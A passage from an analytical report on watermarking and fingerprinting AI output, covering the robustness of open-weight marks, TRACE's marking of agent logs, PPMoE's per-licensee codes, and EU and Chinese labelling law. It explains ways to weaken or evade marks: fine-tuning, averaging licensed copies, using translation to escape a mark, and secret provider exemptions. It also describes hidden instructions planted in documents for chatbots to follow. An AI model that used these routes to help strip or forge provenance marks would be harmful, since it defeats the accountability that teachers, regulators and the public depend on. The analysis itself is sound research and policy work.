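The two sets of results come from different models and test conditions, so the table doesn't show that WoE is better than OpenStamp. In both studies, the fine-tuning used ordinary web text and required no knowledge of the key.

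Shekhar and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning does so much damage. If d is the amount by which the mark raises or lowers each token's score, and r is the later change to that score, then

change in average evidence per token ≈ Cov(d, r)

where Cov is the covariance under the marked model's probabilities. The evidence falls when the later change lowers the tokens that the mark had raised. Training on ordinary text probably tends to do this, since ordinary text doesn't favour those tokens. The formula tracked the measured loss on both models. However, when Shekhar and colleagues calculated a guaranteed upper limit on missed detections, all eight limits came out at 100 per cent, which is no guarantee at all.

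Merging needs no training, and people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) train a watermark to better withstand merging. At every training step, they blend the model with its clean version in random proportions, then adjust the model so that the blend produces watermarked text. When they tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector caught 98.0 per cent of English texts before merging, about the same as the 98.7 per cent for standard training. After merging with one common method, their training raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51.

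Fine-tuning still made the watermark harder to detect. When Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models for a subject such as mathematics, average detection fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent on that subject, and to between 28 and 40 per cent elsewhere. Merging fine-tuned copies of their own model recovered some of this loss. Blending with the clean model was the hardest test in most cases, but a deployer who has the clean model can simply use it instead.

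A cooperating deployer therefore has to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for the favoured user, rather than just change a setting for one account, and accept any effect on quality. The user also remains somewhat exposed, because even with a weakened mark, the chance of detection grows with the number of texts. If the detector catches 28.8 per cent of texts and detections are independent, it has a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten texts.

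Forging the mark is easier than removing it. The marked weights add the mark to any text the model generates, so a deployer can switch off the safety filters and produce marked text that the developer's service would have blocked. A positive result shows that some copy of the model probably generated the text, but it doesn't identify who ran the model.

### A reseller that edits the logs

Some resellers pass requests to a developer's service and sell the results under their own name, without ever receiving the model's weights. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with such a reseller of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The evidence of what an agent did is its log, a list of its decisions and the observations that followed. The reseller stores this log to bill customers, so it can delete or rewrite entries before anyone else sees them. The developer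 wants to prove that its agent produced the log even if the reseller has altered it.

In this threat model, the reseller doesn't have the keys, and it can't rerun the task because the developer's service performs the actions. The edited log also has to remain useful to customers and consistent with the bills. The verifier needs to know which actions were available to the agent at each decision, from a source that the reseller can't edit.

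TRACE adds two marks to the log. The first affects which action the agent chooses:

1. The developer's system uses a key and the preceding actions to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each available action.
2. If the agent gives an action probability P, the system computes r^(1/P) and picks the action with the highest result. Without the key, the choices follow exactly the agent's usual probabilities.
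3. The detector recomputes r for each chosen action and scores it −ln(1 − r).

The scores average 1 per decision in an unrelated log and at least 1 + H/2 in a marked one, where H is the entropy of the decision. With two equally likely actions, the marked average is 1.5. As with text, a decision with only one possible action adds no evidence.

The second mark is the number of observations recorded after each decision. A second key, applied to the decision's position in the log, determines whether there should be one or two. If two are needed, the system adds an entry that repeats information the agent already has. In an unrelated log with one or two observations per decision, each decision has about a half chance of matching the key, so 30 matches out of 30 would happen by chance in about one in a billion logs.

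The system needs both marks because each has a different weakness. Deleting observations changes the counts but leaves the decisions, and rewriting entries changes the recorded decisions but leaves the counts. Gao and colleagues tested this on ToolBench, where tasks involve about 1.4 usable decisions each, treating a z-score of at least 2 as a detection:

| What the reseller does | Mark in the decisions | Mark in the counts |
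|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.34 | 14.34 |
| Deletes 70% of observations | 4.06 | Below 2 |
| Uses a language model to replace every decision with a plausible alternative | −3.51 | 14.34 |

These scores combine more than 100 logs, because one short log contains too little evidence. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with 23 to 25 decisions each, a single log was usually enough. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the first mark was detectable in 87 to 94 per cent of logs and the second in about 85 per cent. The agent completed roughly as many tasks with the marks as without them, although the second mark added 11 or 12 entries to each ALFWorld log.

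Both marks failed when the reseller deleted 70 per cent of the observations and rewrote at least 60 per cent of the decisions. Gao and colleagues consider this acceptable because such a log would no longer be worth selling. That argument assumes the customer is honest. A customer who is working with the reseller doesn't need an accurate log, and may be willing to show an investigator a badly damaged one. The pair could even delete decisions, which the threat model rules out because the log would no longer match the agent's actions. An investigator would notice the mismatch only by consulting the developer's records, and those might be sufficient evidence without a watermark.

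### A different mark in every licensed copy

Developers also license weights to companies that run the models on their own machines. If a copy leaks, the developer wants to know which company's copy it was. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a scheme for marking each copy.

Each licensee gets a code with 16 positions, and each position holds one of four symbols. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for every combination of position and symbol. To issue a copy, it adds the 16 sets that match the licensee's code. Adding them took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer. Each position also has a secret trigger phrase. When a prompt begins with that phrase, the added weight changes make the router select a particular expert, which reveals the symbol at that position.

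The developer can read the code by examining the routing or comparing the weights with the clean model's. If it can only query a suspected service, it sends prompts containing the triggers and works out which code best explains the answers. Liu and colleagues assume that the triggers and the clean weights stay secret, and that the licensee can't afford to train an equivalent model or copy this one through large-scale distillation.

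In tests on five models, the developer recovered every code when it had the weights. When it had only text answers from a service, it recovered 234 of 240 codes completely. The marked models kept 96.9 per cent of the original accuracy on average, though one fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent on a reading test. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, the developer could still read at least 98 per cent of the symbols from the routing. This was a light attack, with only two examples per step, so it doesn't show what would happen after 1,000 larger steps. After the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers were removed, the developer could read only 69 to 77 per cent of the symbols from the routing, but it could still recover all of them by comparing the weights.

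PPMoE identifies copies of a model, not the text they generate. The added weights are designed to have almost no effect without a trigger phrase, so an essay from a licensed copy carries no code for a teacher to find. The scheme could expose a licensee who gave the weights to a user, but wouldn't show that the licensee had helped the user write something.

### Can two licensees combine their copies?

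Two licensees could average their weights in the hope of blurring both codes. PPMoE assigns its symbols at random in the manner of Tardos's fingerprinting codes, which are designed to withstand such coalitions. Liu and colleagues tested coalitions of up to 100 licensees, with the developer able to inspect the averaged weights. The table shows the largest coalition in which the developer correctly named every member in every trial:

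| Code | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 | 2 | None |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 | 50 | 20 |

With the standard 16-position code, the developer could easily identify both of two licensees who averaged their copies, even among 10,000 licensees. With the shortest code and the same number of licensees, it couldn't reliably identify either one. Liu and colleagues also report tracing at least one member of a coalition of 100, but that test had only 100 licensees, so any licensee they picked would have been a member.

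The good results depend on how the licensees combine their copies, and Liu and colleagues tested only averaging. If two averaged copies have different symbols at one position, each symbol's weight changes appear at half strength, and the developer can search for the pair of codes that would produce all the half-strength changes. In fingerprinting theory, colluders can do anything they like at the places where their copies differ. To guarantee tracing against two such colluders among 10,000 users, with a one in 1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent, Tardos's original formula requires 6,800 bits. The sixteenfold shorter codes that Blayer and Tassa simulated would still need about 425 bits, and PPMoE's standard code has 32.

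Combining copies would also weaken the mark in the last layer if the developer gave every licensee a different random Δ. Averaging two copies would halve each licensee's mark and bring the biases closer to the clean model's. With 100 copies, the average would be only a tenth as far from the clean model as a single copy. The removal theorem wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the attacker has seen only one marked version. Giving everyone the same mark avoids this problem, but then the mark can't identify individual licensees.

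### A developer that hands over the clean model

These schemes offer some resistance to a deployer and a user who cooperate without the key, but none if the developer gives them the unwatermarked model. The argument about removal by a provider that switches off its mark also applies here. Shekhar and colleagues generated 500 passages with the unwatermarked version of each model, and the detector flagged none of them.

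In Christ and colleagues' scheme, anyone with the marked weights and the list of Δ values can subtract those values from the marked biases to recover the clean ones. The text detector needs the same list, so an outside auditor who can check open-weight text can also remove the mark from the model. The OpenStamp and PPMoE detectors need the clean model itself. Every auditor with direct access to one of these detectors is therefore another party who must not cooperate with the user. The developer can avoid this by doing all the checking itself, but then everyone else has to trust its results.

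## Whether providers have reason to cooperate with users: law and commercial practice

None of the designs so far can stop a company that has the unmarked model from giving a user its output. How much this matters depends on whether anyone would want to do it. A provider, or one of its employees, may secretly leave the mark off for one user. Other providers may openly offer unmarked output to everyone who asks, or mark nothing at all. Only the secret favour breaks the non-collusion assumption, because nobody should infer anything from a missing mark if the provider is known to leave marks off. But open alternatives make the secret favour less valuable, since a user won't bribe an engineer for something that a rival service offers for free.

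### Who loses when a provider marks its text

*Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that text watermarks have been slow to spread because providers gain little from adding them. If one provider marks its text and the others don't, users who dislike the mark can switch to a competitor or run an open model themselves. The provider loses customers, while the benefit goes to teachers, editors and the public. The paper lists three further obstacles: deciding who may use the detector, the ease of removing marks by paraphrasing, and the unfairness of labelling a text "AI-generated" when a person put real work into prompting and editing.

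OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT fits this account, at least in part. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI developed a text watermark but reportedly decided in 2024 not to add it. The company said it was concerned that even a low false positive rate would cause trouble, that the mark could stigmatise non-native speakers, and that people could easily remove it. The paper also mentions speculation that customers' dislike of watermarks played a part. In a survey, 30 per cent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it marked its output.

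That figure probably overstates the loss. People who say they would leave may not do so, and leaving makes sense only if another service is about as good and doesn't mark its text. Liu and colleagues themselves describe customers putting up with a mark. When Apple began removing copy protection from songs in its iTunes Store in 2007, it kept a tag in each file that identified the buyer. People kept buying because the songs were cheap and the store was convenient.

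Still, few companies had voluntarily added imperceptible watermarks. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three that had deployed them in any form: Google, Meta and Amazon. At that time, someone who wanted unmarked text from a good model could get it without an accomplice by opening an account with a company that didn't watermark its text.

Fábrega and colleagues, who analysed 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, think policy may have to drive adoption of watermarking because it conflicts with providers' business interests. Liu and colleagues, however, think regulation won't be enough, given competition from unregulated regions and from open models that anyone can run.

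Events since then favour regulation, at least for the largest companies. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the provider section of the EU's code of practice on marking (European Commission, 2026). The code requires a hidden watermark in longer texts, so OpenAI has now promised to watermark text, which it decided against in 2024.

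The 103 signatories include an airline, a provincial council and companies that sell detection tools, and a signature is only a promise, so their number is a poor measure of how many AI services mark their output. Amazon, xAI and the image generator Midjourney were not on the list. They have the same legal duty as everyone else, but the law firm Paul, Weiss explains that companies that don't sign must justify their own measures to the authorities.

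Surveys of actual services give better evidence. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. Such a survey can identify a generator that watermarks none of its images, but not one that secretly exempts a single customer.

The law makes collusion between providers and users more valuable as it makes marking more common. A secret exemption, like a removal attack, is worth little while an equally good unmarked model is easy to find, so the quality of open models limits how valuable collusion can become.

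### What a provider would risk

According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, a company that breaks the transparency rules of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

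Whether the maximum fine deters a provider from doing one customer a favour depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the fine. If the provider puts that chance at one in 1,000, a fine of €300 million amounts to an expected cost of €300,000, and a contract with a large company or a government can be worth far more. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real chance. By the same calculation, raising the chance of exposure tenfold would deter at least as much as raising the fine tenfold. When an exemption is well hidden, the low chance of exposure is the law's main weakness.

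If people learned of one exemption, the provider's reputation would suffer, in addition to the fine. People would have reason to suspect more exemptions, and customers who had put up with the mark would feel cheated. A provider with a trusted brand therefore has good reason to refuse, though a provider has less to lose if it marks its output only because it is required to.

An individual employee has different reasons to cooperate with a user than the company does. The employee can keep a bribe or please a friend and risks mainly their job, while the company pays the fine. Fewer people also have to keep the secret. A rogue insider is therefore more plausible than a company policy of secret exemptions, and the company would share the public's interest in stopping the insider.

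Some providers also want the watermark for their own purposes, and Liu and colleagues give two examples. A provider can use its watermark to keep its own output out of the training data for new models, since training on too much synthetic text can make them worse. It can also use the watermark to recognise a competitor's model trained on its answers without permission, because some watermarks carry over to the copy. Both uses give a provider reason to mark nearly all its output, but exempting one customer would not noticeably affect the training data or the evidence of theft. Neither use requires a public detector.

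The same paper warns that these uses depend on the provider's honesty. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, a provider could use the watermark to recognise its own answers and push its model up the rankings. If it recruited voters to help, provider and user would be cooperating to misuse a genuine mark rather than to remove or forge one.

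One of the paper's proposals, *in-context watermarking*, would take the choice of mark away from the provider. A conference organiser hides an instruction in a submitted paper before sending it to reviewers. If a reviewer pastes the paper into a chatbot and asks for a review, the model follows the instruction and writes the review with a pattern that the organiser can recognise. The mark does not depend on a secret key held by the provider. But the provider handles the prompt, so it could delete the hidden instruction for a favoured user. It could also delete such instructions for everyone and honestly cite security, because attackers hide instructions in documents to take control of AI systems.

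### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must work as well as is technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. The Omnibus, a European Union regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) explains.

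Two further documents fill in the details. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, leaving formal adoption until the translations were ready. They explain how the Commission reads the law but don't bind anyone. The code of practice, which the Commission published in June, is voluntary and sets out technical measures. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three texts, describes what providers who sign the code must do:

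- **Images, audio, video and files such as PDFs** need digitally signed metadata as well as a hidden watermark.
- **Text in a chat window or on a web page** needs only a watermark, because it has no file to hold metadata. The watermark is compulsory for texts of more than 200 tokens, even if detection is less reliable than for other media.
- **Shorter texts** need no mark.
- **Detection** must be free of charge for most users. For chat text, providers may limit it for the time being to verified experts such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers.

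The code only encourages providers to offer a visible mark, so a paid subscription that removed a logo from generated pictures but kept the metadata and the watermark would comply. Users who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is one, unless they are acting in a personal, non-professional capacity.

Article 50(2) requires the hidden mark, and the European Commission's guidelines list three explicit exceptions: standard editing such as spellchecking, changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied, and systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A customer's wish for unmarked text isn't among them, so a provider that let any customer switch off the hidden mark, openly or in secret, would seem to break the law.

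The guidelines allow some output to go unmarked. The marking duty does not cover source code. It also may not cover some technical business material, but only if the material stays with a limited group of professionals at the provider and its customer, and safeguards prevent misuse outside that group. A company that wants to publish unmarked articles can't use this exemption.

Translation is an easier way for users to avoid a mark. Under the guidelines, AI translation of a text is a minor alteration that needs no mark, although Orrick's comparison lists translations as not exempt. If the guidelines' wording holds, a user could get a marked essay in Polish from one service and have another translate it into English. The first mark would probably not survive, and the second service would not have to add one. According to the media standards body IPTC, the code calls for signatories to keep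 existing metadata marks when their systems transform content, but chat text has no metadata to keep. Both companies could follow the rules without knowing what the user was doing.

The crime exception comes closest to lawful cooperation between provider and user. An undercover officer, for example, may receive unmarked output, because a mark could expose the operation. The law that authorises the work has to specify its purposes and circumstances, but it doesn't have to name the AI system, and authorities other than the police can qualify. If the same system also serves ordinary customers, their output still needs a mark, so the provider may need a way to turn the mark off for some accounts. Although that switch would have a lawful purpose, an employee could misuse it to give a friend unmarked output.

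### Two side effects of the guidelines

The Commission wants marks to show how content came about, not who made it. Its guidelines say that providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. This protects users from the tracking that per-account keys make possible, but it is hard to reconcile with schemes that trace a text to the account that requested it. Investigators would need evidence other than the mark to establish who received a forged or unmarked text.

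The guidelines also anticipate standard detectors that any third party can use, ideally on their own device. A provider may use its own detection service only until a common standard emerges. Orrick gives 2 February 2027 as the code's date for making detection work across providers. With a green-list watermark, on-device detection would put the secret key on every user's device, and people could forge the mark without a provider's help. A signed watermark would avoid this problem, but it is much more fragile.

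### China's exception for visible labels

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, distinguish explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, from implicit labels in a file's data, which users don't easily notice. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, makes a similar distinction, which Fábrega and colleagues summarize as one between "manifest" disclosures, which are easy to perceive, and "latent" disclosures, which are present but not manifest.

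The Chinese measures openly allow a provider to leave out the visible label when a user asks. Article 9 attaches two conditions:

1. The service agreement must make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it.
2. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

The article does not regulate price, so a provider could apparently offer unlabelled output only to paying customers. The user must declare the content as AI-generated when publishing it online.

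Article 5, which covers the hidden label, has no such exception. The label must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content, but it only has to be in the file's metadata. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. If a user obtains a text without a visible label and copies the words into a new document, the hidden label isn't copied with them. The provider has still complied with the measures, even though the new document has neither label.

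Article 10 forbids anyone, including users, to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal a label, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. The ban on helping covers a provider that strips or forges a label for a customer. A provider that never added the hidden label may not have "deleted" anything, but it would have broken Article 5.

Under Article 6, platforms must also check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn readers if they find it. If they find no label and the user declares nothing, they must still add a warning when they detect other traces of AI. This second check could catch a careless user who is colluding with the provider, but it depends on software that estimates from the content whether AI made it.

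| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Required; signatories to the code must use a watermark, plus signed metadata in files | Required in file metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible label from the provider | Optional | Required in specified situations, but the provider may omit it at a user's request |
| Hidden mark left out at a user's request | No exception | No exception |
| Records of marking | The code encourages logging but doesn't require it | Logs for at least six months when the provider omits the visible label |

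### What an inspector could find

According to Digital Policy Alert, the enforcement powers of the European AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, have been in force since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus makes the Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, and impose fines and periodic penalty payments. National authorities supervise most other providers, generally including a start-up that builds a writing assistant on another company's model. The start-up remains responsible for compliance even if it relies on the model maker's watermark.

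These powers go well beyond what an outside researcher can do. Testing a provider's output would reveal widespread failures to mark, but would almost certainly miss one exempt account, as the sampling calculations for VOW showed. An inspector on the premises could ask which settings control the watermark, which accounts have different settings, who changed them and who has used the key. Those questions could expose a standing exemption, because it has to be stored somewhere.

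The answers may not exist. The guidelines don't require providers to record the full history of each piece of content, and they say providers should delete personal data used in detection once it has served its purpose. A careful insider also wouldn't create a standing exemption. They could switch the watermark off for a few minutes, or run a copy of the model on another machine, where the inspected settings don't apply. An inspector who found one unmarked essay would still have to rule out editing, translation and detection error.

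The logs China requires may help with exemptions that providers grant openly. If a file lacks a visible label, the reference number in its hidden label could lead to a record that the user asked for the visible one to be left out. Providers must also submit material about their labelling when they register an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment. But the measures leave enforcement to several regulators under other laws, and they don't specify what those regulators may inspect. Someone who secretly leaves out the hidden label has no reason to create a log entry, and the file then has no reference number. Even an accurate log may no longer exist by the time anyone asks about a year-old thesis.

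An inspector's best chance is therefore a tip from a colleague, a former employee or the user. With an account name and a date, the inspector could compare the provider's billing and computing records with the output that went through the marking system. If the model had generated 50,000 tokens for that account and the marking system had processed none of them, the provider would have to explain the difference.
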